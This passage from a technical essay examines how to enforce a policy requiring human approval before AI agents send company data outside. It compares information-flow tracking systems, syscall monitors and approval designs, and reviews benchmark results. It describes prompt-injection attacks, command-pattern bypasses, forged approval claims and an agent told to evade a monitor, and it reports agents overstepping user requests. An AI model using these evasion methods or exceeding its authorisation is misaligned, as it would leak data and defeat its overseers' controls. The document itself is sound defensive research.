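`KnownPublicUrl(a)` would hold only for fetching a recorded URL with no content attached to the request. OpenAI claims only that its check prevents quiet leaks through the URL itself.

### Ten proposed steps

The table compares two definitions of an external transfer. Under the domain test, a step counts if it submits content to an address whose domain is not on the company's list. The list contains the company's own domain and that of a shared file service. Under the control test, a step counts if it may cause any data to reach an account or machine that the company doesn't control. The table leaves out the exceptions for contracts and known public URLs.

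| Proposed step | Domain test | Control test | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post the customer file to an unknown website | External transfer | External transfer | An outsider runs the website |
| Copy the customer file to a temporary folder on the same machine | No | No | A local path is not a destination |
| Email a subsidiary that has its own domain | External transfer | No | The parent company runs the subsidiary's accounts |
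| Email a company mailing list | No | External transfer | Two subscribers work elsewhere |
| Save a file to a supplier's folder on the shared file service | No | External transfer | The supplier owns the folder |
| Fetch a link on a listed domain | No | External transfer | The link redirects to an outside website |
| Look up a customer's name in a public search engine | No | External transfer | The search company receives the name |
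| Install a package from a public registry | No | External transfer | The request goes to the registry |
| Post an outside link in the company's chat | No | External transfer | The chat service fetches a preview |
| Call `convert_file` on another firm's server | No | External transfer | The firm receives the file's contents |

The domain test misses seven of these steps and needlessly holds up one email. These are deliberately hard cases, so the share of errors can't be used to estimate how often the test fails in ordinary work. The control test classifies them correctly only if the company has facts that aren't in the request, such as who subscribes to the list and where the tool runs.

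A missing `Inside` fact only causes a needless request for approval, but a missing `Reaches` fact can cause a leak. If nobody has recorded that `convert_file` sends data out, the rule allows the call. A further rule, for tools whose data flows nobody has described, closes this gap:

```
Reaches(a, "unknown") :- ToolCall(a, t), not Described(t).
```

### Typed tools and a general shell

A typed tool has named arguments with fixed meanings. The engine can read the destination of an `http_request` call from the URL argument, and that of a `send_email` call from the recipient fields, including cc and bcc. Many programming agents also have a shell, a tool that runs any command the agent writes. Its only argument is the text of the command, so the engine has to work out the destination from that text. The command may also start a program that contacts several websites.

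The usual shortcut is to look for particular text in a command. Palumbo and colleagues give the example of a programming agent that must pass security scans before publishing code. Their predicate `IsPush` holds when the command contains "git push". According to Anthropic's documentation for its programming agent, Claude Code, a rule against `git push` doesn't match the same command with an option between the two words. A pattern meant to restrict the download program `curl` to one website also fails when the command stores the address in a variable. Anthropic says that a rule of this kind is not a security boundary. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe such patterns as guardrails against accidents, and add that rules on tool calls don't govern the processes those calls start.

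Anthropic recommends blocking network programs in the shell and giving the agent a typed tool, `WebFetch`, with a list of allowed domains. The programming tool Cursor has rules of the same form. An agent that has `WebFetch` and an unrestricted shell can still reach any URL through the shell, so Anthropic also advises adding a network restriction that doesn't depend on the command's text.

The problem also affects rules about past steps. Sistla and colleagues wrote a rule in Dogwood, AWS's language for rules over an agent's history, to stop the agent from uploading any file it had copied from a protected inventory in the past 24 hours and not rewritten since. The rule works for a single copy if the agent has a typed tool for copying, because the history then contains the source and destination of each copy. With a shell, the history contains only command strings, so the rule has to match the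 copying command word for word and misses any other command with the same effect.

### Tether's upload policies

Sistla and colleagues' system, Tether, observes what a command does instead of interpreting its text. It runs the command on a disposable layer over the file system and records its system calls (requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or connect to a network). Meanwhile, a local proxy holds all outgoing network requests. If the rules permit everything observed so far, Tether forwards the requests and keeps the changes to files; otherwise it discards them.

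This turns an arbitrary shell command into something like a series of typed tool calls. When a program that has read local files contacts a website, Tether reports `uploadNet(src, dest)` for each of those files. When a program has read none, it reports `sendNet(dest)`, which also covers the lookup of a domain name. Tether reports both the numerical address and every associated domain name, so a false name can't hide the real address. In Tether's language, the company's policy could look like this:

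```
rule company_upload : on uploadNet(src, dest)
  if σ[src, content] ⊑ Public ∨ dest ∈ CompanyHosts
  then allow else deny "upload needs approval"
```

The condition holds if the file's label is no more restrictive than "Public" or if the destination is on the company's list. Copies inherit the label, so the rule also covers the agent's copies of protected files. A complete policy would also check what the agent has read and any data it sends without a file. The prototype can only allow or deny, so it would need an extension to ask a person for approval.

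The policy that Sistla and colleagues tested has more levels of restriction. Secret data may go only to the local network, and sensitive data may also go to the application's own services, such as its database. Data with the milder label "Internal" may go to any host that is not on a denylist. The company's policy would require approval for such transfers. A further rule can restrict all traffic to hosts declared for the task, but by default it accepts every host.

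Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of programming agents from two benchmarks through this policy. Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7 per cent. Only seven of the 74 involved an undeclared host, but that count is a weak guide to how often a strict allowlist would stop harmless runs, because tasks that kept the default could not cause this error. They also gave the same runs to Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each action. With the policy in its instructions, Auto Mode stopped fewer harmless runs (3.5 per cent) but missed 37 attacks, partly because it treated unlisted hosts inconsistently. It also failed to detect attacks hidden inside scripts.

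The perfect score covers only runs whose actions Tether can model, which excludes those with background processes or database queries. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy on runs from the benchmarks, so the policy may do less well on unfamiliar work. In a separate test, they told an agent to get around the monitor, and the agent's success rate fell from 40 per cent to zero over three versions as they fixed gaps in the tracing. The prototype decrypts secure web traffic only for the test's simulated websites, so on a real shared file service it could identify the domain but not whether an upload was going to the company's folder or the supplier's.

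## Which data the rule protects and how it is tracked

An external transfer breaks the company's policy only if it carries company data. The company therefore has to decide which data to label, and the software has to pass each label on to every message that may draw on the data. If the company leaves data unlabelled or the software drops a label, the engine cannot derive `CarriesCompanyData` for a step that sends that data, so it releases the step.

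### Three scopes for the rule

The broadest rule ignores what the data is:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), not Approved(a).
```

Forgetting to label data cannot break this rule. But the rule also requires approval when an agent that has opened no company files tries to look up a supplier's phone number on the web.

A rule limited to labelled data, like the company's rule with `CarriesCompanyData`, lets the agent search and write freely until it reads something with the label. The written policy covers all "company data", which includes the canteen menu as well as the customer file. If the company labels only sensitive files, it avoids many approval requests but also narrows its policy, and the person who does the labelling may not have the authority to narrow it.

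The narrowest rule requires two labels at once. Palumbo and colleagues call it the toxic-flow policy:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

`Tainted(a)` means untrusted input may have influenced step *a*, and `HasSecret(a)` means the step carries sensitive data. The rule targets prompt injection. In a test with five attacks on a GPT-4.1-mini agent, it blocked all six attempts to email secret files to an outsider and allowed all five legitimate internal emails.

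The toxic-flow rule is closely related to advice, reported by Help Net Security, not to give one agent sensitive data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Under the rule, an agent can have all three, but once it has used the first two in a workflow, it can't communicate externally in that workflow. It could summarise a supplier's document in one workflow and send records to an auditor in another. Like the advice, the rule doesn't help when a single task needs all three.

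The toxic-flow rule is too narrow for the company's policy because it allows mistakes that involve no untrusted text, such as emailing the customer file to the wrong accountant. The company could still use both rules, denying any step labelled as carrying both company data and untrusted text, and asking a person about any step with only the company data label.

### Where the labels come from

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) attach two labels to data when a tool first returns it. A confidentiality label records who may read the data, and an integrity label records whether it comes from a trusted source. For an email, the permitted readers are the sender and recipients.

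In the tests, a field was labelled untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. This is a fair way to test whether the checks work when the labels are right. But a company can't know in advance where an attacker will write, so it should treat anything an outsider could have written as untrusted.

Costa and colleagues treat the employee's own request as trusted and public by default. If an employee pastes a customer's complaint into her request and the agent types part of it into a public search engine, the complaint has no label, so the rule allows the search. But if the company labels every request as company data, every workflow starts with that label, and the rule becomes as broad as one that ignores labels. The company could compromise by treating typed instructions as public and having employees attach confidential material as files, which the software can label.

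*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) labels results from tools that nobody has described as "unknown" instead of counting them all as company data. The software resolves the label only when a check needs the answer. If it can't, the check fails and the send stays blocked.

They also describe a tool, `share_legal_packet`, that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. The agent's prompt contains nothing confidential before the call, so a check of the prompt's labels alone would let the ledger be sent. APPA therefore adds the labels that the tool is expected to produce before it decides whether to allow the call. The company would have to record these expected labels for every tool that both reads and sends data.

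### Following the labels through a workflow

Palumbo and colleagues work through an attack much like the supplier example, except that the data leaves by email. They number the events as follows:

- v0: the system message sets up the agent.
- v1: the user asks for a summary of a supplier's document.
- v2: the agent calls `read_file` on the document.
- v3: the tool returns the text, including a hidden instruction.
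- v4: the agent calls `read_file` on a sensitive internal file.
- v5: the tool returns the file's contents.
- v6: the agent proposes `send_email` to an outside address.

The software supplies two labels, `UntrustedInput(v3)` and `SensitiveInput(v5)`. Four rules pass them on, in the same way as the rules for `CarriesCompanyData`:

```
Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
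HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), HasSecret(f).
```

The engine first derives `Tainted(v3)`. The document, v3, was in the prompt when the agent requested the internal file, so the request, v4, depends on it and is tainted too. The file's contents, v5, depend on v4. They are also tainted, even though the company wrote the file, because the attacker may have chosen which file the agent opened. The engine also derives `HasSecret(v5)`. The email, v6, depends on everything before it, so it gets both labels and the toxic-flow rule denies it. If the agent had sent the email straight after v3, the engine could not have derived `HasSecret` and the email could have gone out.

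The wording of the email does not affect the tracking. If the agent had translated the file into French or encoded it as digits, v6 would still depend on v5. A content filter, which looks for personal data in outgoing text, could miss both versions, but it is still useful for data that nobody has labelled.

### Why tracking blocks legitimate messages

Nobody can reliably tell from a model's output which parts of the prompt influenced it, so FORGE treats each output as depending on the whole prompt. Costa and colleagues make the same assumption in their system, FIDES.

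They arrange labels in a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a join, meaning the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. If *z* is derived from *x* and *y*, its label is

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

where ⊔ stands for the join. The join of "public" and "secret" is "secret". If the labels are sets of permitted readers, the join is their intersection. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla may read a contract, while Ben, Carla and Dev may read a price list. Only Ben and Carla may then receive a message that draws on both.

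The label on the agent's prompt can therefore only get stricter. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that once a label blocks a send, nothing the agent reads afterwards can unblock it.

Costa and colleagues measured how the checks affected task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work, banking, travel booking and Slack messaging. They used an ordinary GPT-4o agent and none of the benchmark's prompt-injection attacks. When they turned on checks for both labels, the share of tasks completed fell from 98.8 to 37.5 per cent in banking and from 93.3 to 20 per cent on Slack. It did not fall in travel, where many tools may run after the agent has read untrusted text, as long as no confidential data gets out.

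*SPA* (2026) tested a different agent, which plans its actions before it reads any outside data. Turning on the flow checks cut the share of tasks it completed from 53 to 29 per cent. The checks also stopped the only attacks that had succeeded without them, four in 949 attacked runs. They typically blocked a step because the agent had passed untrusted text to a tool that requires trusted input.

These figures don't apply directly to the company's rule, which has no condition about trust. An agent under that rule could read untrusted documents without restriction. It would lose as much as these agents did only if it sent most of its external messages after reading company data.

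### How FIDES limits the spread

A model's output can't depend on text that the model has never seen. FIDES uses this to limit the spread of labels. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the prompt has, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only a name, such as `#read_emails_0`. The model can pass this name to another tool, and FIDES then fills in the contents.

Suppose a user asks the agent to forward her three latest emails to a colleague on Slack. The agent calls `read_emails`, then calls `send_message` with the variable `#read_emails_0` as the text. A hidden instruction in one of the emails has no effect because the planning model never reads it. If the user wants a summary, a second, quarantined model reads the emails and stores its summary in another variable. Quarantined means the model has no tools, so an injected instruction can spoil the summary but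 can't start an action.

Sometimes the planning model needs a fact about a variable's contents, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, so an attacker controls at most one bit of what the planning model receives. The label records this limit, and a policy can allow such answers where it would forbid free text. The planning model can also read the variable's full contents, but then the prompt takes on the stricter label.

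Under the company's rule, this would let an agent pass the customer file to an internal spreadsheet tool and then write to a supplier without approval, because the file's contents would never have entered the prompt. If the agent put the variable in the message, the label would come with it and the rule would hold the message. Costa and colleagues hid only untrusted data in their tests, not confidential data, so the results don't show how well this would work for a rule about company data.

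With the checks on for both agents, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent when using GPT-4o, and 16 points more when using OpenAI's reasoning model o1. After removing misjudged cases, the researchers found no successful attack on either agent with the checks on. Without the checks, 21 attacks on FIDES succeeded because nothing stopped the planning model from opening untrusted variables and continuing as normal.

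### How CaMeL differs

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues also published in 2025, fixes the plan before the agent reads any outside data. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how the original works. A privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls a quarantined model to extract information from untrusted text. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, then checks the tags against the policy at each tool call.

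Both systems combine labels with the dual-model idea that Willison proposed in 2023. The main difference is that CaMeL's plan can't change in response to what a tool returns, whereas FIDES lets the planning model read the result, which then restricts what the model can do. CaMeL therefore can't carry out a request such as "do everything on the list in this email". *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) says that dual-model designs in general have no solution for tasks whose steps are in untrusted data.

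Neither FIDES nor CaMeL catches every case in which an agent's choice reveals data. Suppose an agent writes to one supplier if a customer's order is above €10,000 and to another if it is below. The message may contain no customer data, but its recipient learns something about the order. FIDES deliberately does not track this kind of leak. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing it would mean blocking nearly every outward call after the agent has read anything confidential. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) finds a similar gap in CaMeL, which can fail to label a value when the program skips a branch, even though skipping it reveals something about the condition. Each leak is small, but an outsider who can trigger the workflow repeatedly may learn much more.

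### Later results for FIDES and CaMeL

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked on FIDES, object to how earlier studies measured the drawbacks of such checks. Those studies counted a blocked step as a failure for the protected agent, but compared that agent with one that was free to do anything. In practice, companies often require approval for every consequential action, and labels can show which of these actions are safe to take without approval.

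On AgentDojo, basic label checks reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the share of tasks completed. Kolluri and colleagues then extended FIDES into Prudentia, which tells the planning model about the labels and rules so that it can avoid opening variables unnecessarily. Prudentia completed up to 9 per cent more tasks than FIDES without human help and reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. If a company's rule lets a person approve a blocked transfer, counting approvals is more useful than counting blocked steps.

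Prudentia can also ask a person to vouch for a document once, which changes only its trust label, instead of approving each action that follows from it. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar request to make confidential data public, because whether such data is safe to release depends on the situation. Under the company's rule, someone would still have to approve each transfer.

Researchers disagree about how much CaMeL reduces an agent's utility. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss "comparatively modest" and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, report much worse results from their own adaptation of CaMeL. It completed between 18 and 31 per cent of harmless AgentDojo tasks, depending on the model, while unprotected agents completed 65 to 88 per cent. The adaptation completed no tasks on AgentDyn,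 a benchmark whose tasks often include legitimate instructions from third parties.

Zhang and colleagues tested CaMeL as a competitor to their own system, and another implementation might do better. But their results don't suggest that better models will solve the problem. The adapted CaMeL did best with GPT-4o mini, the oldest of the four models, and completed only 20 per cent of tasks with the much newer DeepSeek-v4-pro. The score of zero on AgentDyn is easier to explain, since a fixed plan can't include steps the agent only learns about later.

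### FORGE's comparison on AgentDojo

Palumbo and colleagues compared two sets of rules inside FORGE, using the same agent for both. One set, the information-flow policy, follows FIDES. It forbids consequential actions once the prompt contains untrusted text, and it forbids sending confidential data to anyone without permission to read it.

Their own provenance policy examines where each argument of a tool call came from. The main rule for destinations is, slightly shortened:

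```
Deny(a) :- IsSink(a), Tainted(a), DestValue(a, v), not Anchored(v).
```

`IsSink(a)` marks a step that can send data, and `DestValue(a, v)` gives its destination. `Anchored(v)` holds if the destination appears in the user's request, in a list the operator maintains, or in another trusted source. After reading a supplier's document, the agent can therefore still write to an address the user typed, but not to one it found in the document.

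Other rules check whether the user asked for this kind of action and for this particular target. If she asks the agent to delete her largest file, FORGE finds the largest one in the file listing and compares it with the agent's choice. If the agent lists the files again after the deletion, a different file will be the largest, and the agent could delete that too. Another rule therefore denies a deletion if any listing in the prompt shows a different file as the largest.

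Palumbo and colleagues tested each set of rules on a GPT-4o agent in five sweeps, each with 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacked runs. The runs in the table also used a defence built into AgentDojo that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. In the tool filter, another AgentDojo defence, a language model decides from the user's request which tools the agent may use.

| Added protection | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success | Attack success by effect |
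|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even if the agent only attempts the attacker's actions. The last column leaves out attacks in which FORGE blocked all of these actions. By this count, 10 attacks out of 4,745 succeeded under the provenance policy and 12 under the information-flow policy. All of them got the agent to recommend the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which FORGE did not check. In the supplier example, the final answer goes to an employee, so no data leaves the company. If the agent answers customers directly, its final answer is an external transfer, so the software has to check it like any other step.

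The two sets of rules differed in attack success by no more than the variation between sweeps, but the agent completed nearly twice as many harmless tasks under the provenance policy. It could continue after reading untrusted text if the user had already named the destination. The 33.2 per cent does not measure FIDES as a whole, because AgentDojo's agent could not hide data in variables.

The tested version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current agents. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, attacks on unprotected agents using newer models succeeded between 3 and 7 per cent of the time. The attacks in AgentDojo also follow fixed templates, whereas an attacker who knew a company's rules could look for gaps in them.

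The company would have to change the provenance policy before using it. The policy's destination rule does not depend on whether a message is confidential, so the agent could email the customer file to any address the employee had typed. The company's policy allows this only if typing the address counts as approving the transfer.

### ActGov's use of a language model

FORGE can check where an address came from by searching for the exact address in the user's request. This doesn't work if the user wrote "our auditor" and the agent looked up the address, or if the agent paraphrased a passage from a file. Zhang and colleagues' system, ActGov, uses a language model to determine where such a parameter came from.

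The language model classifies facts such as whether a recipient's address came from an untrusted source, choosing each value from a short, fixed list. Ordinary code supplies simpler facts, such as the name of the tool. A program, rather than the language model, then applies the rules to these values to determine whether the action may go ahead. Before deployment, a solver searches all combinations of values for one in which the rules would violate a set of security requirements. If it finds none, this proves that the rules meet those requirements for any facts the software might supply.

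The proof does not cover whether the facts are true. If the language model wrongly classifies the attacker's address as coming from the user, the engine applies the rules correctly and still releases the email. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that extraction relies on the model's understanding of language, but they expect fewer errors because the model answers only narrow questions. This is plausible, but an attacker could write hidden text to make the model answer wrongly.

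The guarantee for the whole system therefore depends on how often the model classifies parameters correctly, which researchers can measure but not prove. When FORGE wrongly treats an output as depending on the whole prompt, it only delays a harmless message. An error by ActGov's model can either delay a harmless message or release data.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests of ActGov on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded with any of the four models, and the agents completed 61 to 76 per cent of harmless tasks. On AgentDyn, at most 0.7 per cent of attacks succeeded. They had developed each set of rules on other attacks from the same benchmark, with people reviewing the results. When they applied the AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 10 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 77 per cent without protection. A company would therefore need to develop the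 rules on its own workflows.

### Whether provenance tracking is necessary

Palumbo and colleagues argue that many policies for agents need provenance, because whether an email is safe can depend on what influenced it.

Others doubt that the extra mechanisms are worthwhile. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a simple sanitizer, which cleans tool results before the agent reads them, protects at least as well as CaMeL on AgentDojo. For the median task, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens (units of text) as an unprotected agent, while the sanitizer needed about half as many. In FORGE's comparison, the tool filter also stopped most attacks, and the agent completed more tasks with it than with either set of rules.

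This is a good argument if the aim is to make prompt injection rare with little overhead. But the sanitizer and the tool filter both rely on a language model's judgment, so like other neural guardrails they offer no guarantee. The sanitizer also doesn't help when an agent mistakenly sends the customer file to the wrong person, because there is no injected text to remove.

A better argument against tracking is that the company's policy doesn't strictly need it, because requiring approval for every external transfer keeps company data inside without labels. Tracking only reduces the number of approvals, so its value depends on the agent's work. Labels would avoid most approvals for an agent that researches suppliers on the web and opens an internal file once a week, but almost none for a customer-service agent that draws on customer records in nearly every message.

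If that agent works alone, a two-state monitor like Schneider's is enough. More detailed tracking becomes useful when several agents share the work, when the software hides data from the planning model, or when the rules apply to individual arguments. A company that is unsure could begin with the broadest rule and record how many approved transfers contain company data. If most do, labels would save little work.

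## What counts as human approval

The rule allows a step to send data outside the company once the engine has the fact `Approved` for that step. If the software records an approval that nobody gave, the data leaves the company even though the engine applied the rule correctly. The written policy requires only "human approval", so the company still has to decide who may give it, what it covers, how long it lasts and how the engine receives it.

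### The parts of an approval

The company can store each approval as a record and have a rule compare the record with the proposed step:

```
Approved(a) :- Approval(r, p, h, w), MayApprove(p),
               Digest(a, h), InWorkflow(a, w),
               not Expired(r), not Used(r).
```

Here *r* is the record, *p* is the person who approved, *w* is the workflow and *h* is a digest, a short value that software computes from the complete tool call. In practice, the digest changes whenever any part of the call changes. Under the rule, step *a* is approved if an authorised person approved exactly this call in this workflow, and the approval has not expired or been used.

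`MayApprove` holds for the people the company trusts to make the decision. It should probably exclude the employee who started the workflow, because she wants the task finished. Palumbo and colleagues note that a recursive rule can follow a reporting chain, so a manager's own manager could also approve.

The digest has to cover every destination and all the content. Suppose a manager approves an email of customer records to the auditor, and the agent then adds an outside address in the cc field. A rule that only checked that the auditor was among the recipients would release the message. Or the manager may have seen a file with 50 sample records, which the agent then replaces with the full list under the same file name. The digest therefore has to cover the file's contents as well as its name. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026)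 describes an approval system of this kind, which ties each approval to the arguments the reviewer saw and checks again if they change.

No program can test the purpose of a transfer, but the company can store the stated purpose for the approver and later auditors to judge. It can also tie the approval to one workflow, so that approval to send records for the annual audit doesn't cover sending the same records to the same address in an unrelated task. An expiry time matters because circumstances change. For example, the auditor's contract may end next month.

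Palumbo and colleagues wrote two confirmation rules for simulated customer service, one for an airline and one for retail. Under the airline rule, a customer's "yes" anywhere earlier in the conversation counts as confirmation for any reservation, so agreeing to change one booking would also confirm the cancellation of another. Under the retail rule, an earlier "yes" counts only if the agent's proposal named the same order and the same arguments. FORGE blocked 27 calls in 1,368 retail runs because this confirmation was missing. The retail rule is the better model for data transfers.

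### Why the agent cannot report the approval

Suppose the hidden line in the supplier's document also says that the finance director has already approved the transfer. The agent believes it and calls `http_request` with an extra argument, `approved: true`. If the engine turned that argument into an `Approved` fact, the attacker would in effect have approved the transfer. Even without an attack, the agent can wrongly report approval by reading "OK, thanks" as consent to something the employee never considered. The engine therefore shouldn't count the agent's statement that "the user agreed" as approval, because it comes from the same model that the rule is supposed to check.

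The record therefore has to reach the engine by a route that the agent can't write to. For example, a manager could log in to an approvals page whose server sends the signed decision to the engine. FORGE already handles the user's identity this way, checking credentials itself instead of trusting the agent's software. The agent must also have no access to the approvals page, because an agent that controls a manager's browser while she is logged in could give the approval itself.

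Palumbo and colleagues built a gate of this kind for a personal assistant made up of several agents. When an outside client asks about an unreleased product, FORGE holds back the answer until the event graph contains a vice-president's approval. The model can't get around this check by rewording. But the rule accepts any result from the approval tool that contains the string "approved", which would include "not approved". A yes-or-no field would be safer. The rule also doesn't tie the approval to a particular answer, so one approval could release more than the vice-president intended.

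### Requests, exemptions and other agents

An employee who types "send the customer file to our auditor" has asked for a transfer, but she has not necessarily approved it. She may lack the authority, and she has not seen what the agent will attach. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, separates what a task requires from what the user wants to decide personally. A user may ask an agent to book a ride to the airport and still want it to check with her before paying. The company could accept a request as approval if an authorised person names the exact file and address, though the software would still have to compare both with the agent's final tool call.

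A standing exemption allows a class of transfers in advance, such as the monthly payroll file for the payroll provider. A person wrote the exemption, but nobody reviews each payload. The programming tools Copilot CLI and Codex similarly separate one-off approvals from permission for a session or longer, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions. The company can give exemptions their own predicate, `Exempt(a)`, so that its records show which transfers a person reviewed.

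One agent may also be set up to approve what another does. Palumbo and colleagues' drug-safety test shows how rules can limit such approval. The system, MALADE, uses five agents to assess whether a class of drugs affects a health outcome. One of them fetches drug labels from the database of the FDA, the American drug regulator. The policy requires that agent to act for a user with the right role and to get approval through a tool called `register_fda_usage` before it contacts the database. The approval lasts for one session, and the agent needs a new one each time another agent gives it a new job, because that starts a new session.

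Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unapproved requests to the database in 15 runs. When FORGE was used, it blocked all 40 unapproved attempts, and each time the agent obtained approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions, and the average run took 67 seconds with FORGE, up from 59 without it.

This approval came from within the agent system, not from a person. FORGE's message after each denial even told the agent to keep calling the approval tool until it succeeded. The test shows that an engine can enforce the order of steps and stop an old approval from carrying over, but it doesn't show whether anyone considered the request. The company's rule also needs a narrower scope, because an approval for a whole session would let the agent send the auditor one file with permission and a second without it.

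### Pausing and resuming a workflow

A person may take hours to answer, so the software has to be able to pause a workflow and resume it later. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes how IBM's open-source agent CUGA does this. CUGA's model writes code that calls tools. Before the code runs, the software scans it for tools that need approval. If it finds one, it pauses the workflow and resumes only after someone approves. In the paper's demonstration, a reworded request gets past an earlier filter and the agent writes code to delete a database, but the pause stops the code from running.

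Operators can configure CUGA to approve actions automatically, but this is a standing exemption and shouldn't be recorded as human approval under the company's policy. CUGA also checks for approval before the code runs. If the same code reads the customer file and uploads it, the file's contents haven't yet been loaded into the agent's workspace, so the reviewer can see the code but not the data it will send. For data transfers, the software should pause just before the call that sends the data, when every argument has its final value.

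With a pause at that point, the upload in the supplier example would go like this:

1. The engine returns "ask". The software holds the `http_request`, saves the state of the workflow and computes the digest of the call.
2. The approvals page shows the manager the destination, the content and the stated purpose.
3. The manager decides, and the server stores her identity and decision with the digest.
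4. The software computes the digest again and asks the engine for a new verdict, since the file or the rules may have changed while the manager was at lunch.
5. If the verdict is "allow", the software sends the request and marks the approval as used. If the manager refused or the request for approval timed out, the agent receives a denial and continues without the transfer.

### Whether people read what they approve

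The most serious objection is that people who must approve many requests stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of its programming agent approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most of the commands were probably harmless. But the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent showed them, so they were capable of refusing.

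Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. They caught about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used these results to argue for replacing prompts with its own classifier, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an employee with customer data. Even so, 13.6 per cent is very low for a safeguard that many companies treat as their last. An attacker who controls an agent could also exploit the decline over a session by sending many harmless requests before the harmful one.

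Fatigue can lead people to abandon approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the approval was automatic, often because the user had switched prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31 cases the prompt didn't tell the user enough. For example, someone who approves a routine-looking request to run `python3 setup.py` is also approving everything inside the script.

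### Ways to get better decisions

One remedy is to ask people less often. Kolluri and colleagues found that labelling data can spare people many needless requests. But Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on, so asking less often isn't enough. Yan's experiment, in which 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day, gives another reason for doubt. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved every action individually. Others first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or sending information.

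The standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they also blocked fewer excessive actions overall. Participants who judged every action approved 40.3 per cent of the excessive ones, while those with standing rules approved 66.8 per cent of the excessive actions that reached them. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision. The two approval rates aren't quite comparable, because people who chose "never" for a kind of action saw no prompts for it, and the remaining group may have been more permissive to begin with. Even so, Yan's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that fewer prompts automatically bring more careful answers.

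Showing people what they are about to release seems more promising. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction gets the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so an ordinary approval prompt would not reveal the problem, which lies in how the agent made the file.

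They had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests, using one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
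| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen shows, for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, with links to the events that prove it. These facts come from a recorder outside the agent, so the agent can't make its own request look better than it is. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Whether arranging it well helps further is uncertain, because the estimated difference between the last two screens is 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval that includes zero.

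The company already has most of what such a screen needs, because FORGE's event graph records which files each step depends on. Instead of a tool name and a URL, an approver could see "customer records from the sales database, to a website whose owner we don't know". But even in the best case, reviewers still approved a quarter of unsafe requests. Those reviewers knew their job was to judge requests, and half the requests they saw were unsafe. A manager who sees one unsafe request in a thousand will probably be less alert.

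The company could also make the rule require approval records from two different people. If two reviewers each caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous requests and their errors were independent, together they would catch about 25 per cent. By the same calculation, two reviewers using the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study would let through about 6 per cent of unsafe requests instead of 24. The real gain is likely to be smaller, because both people see the same screen and each may rely on the other to read it. A second approval always takes up another person's time, which makes sense for a transfer of the whole customer database but hardly for a delivery note.

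For rare and sensitive transfers, the company could take the agent out of the process. Anthropic's classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them must leave the automatic mode or run the command herself. Someone who has to find the file and type the address is less likely to send it out of habit.

### Returning the denial to the agent

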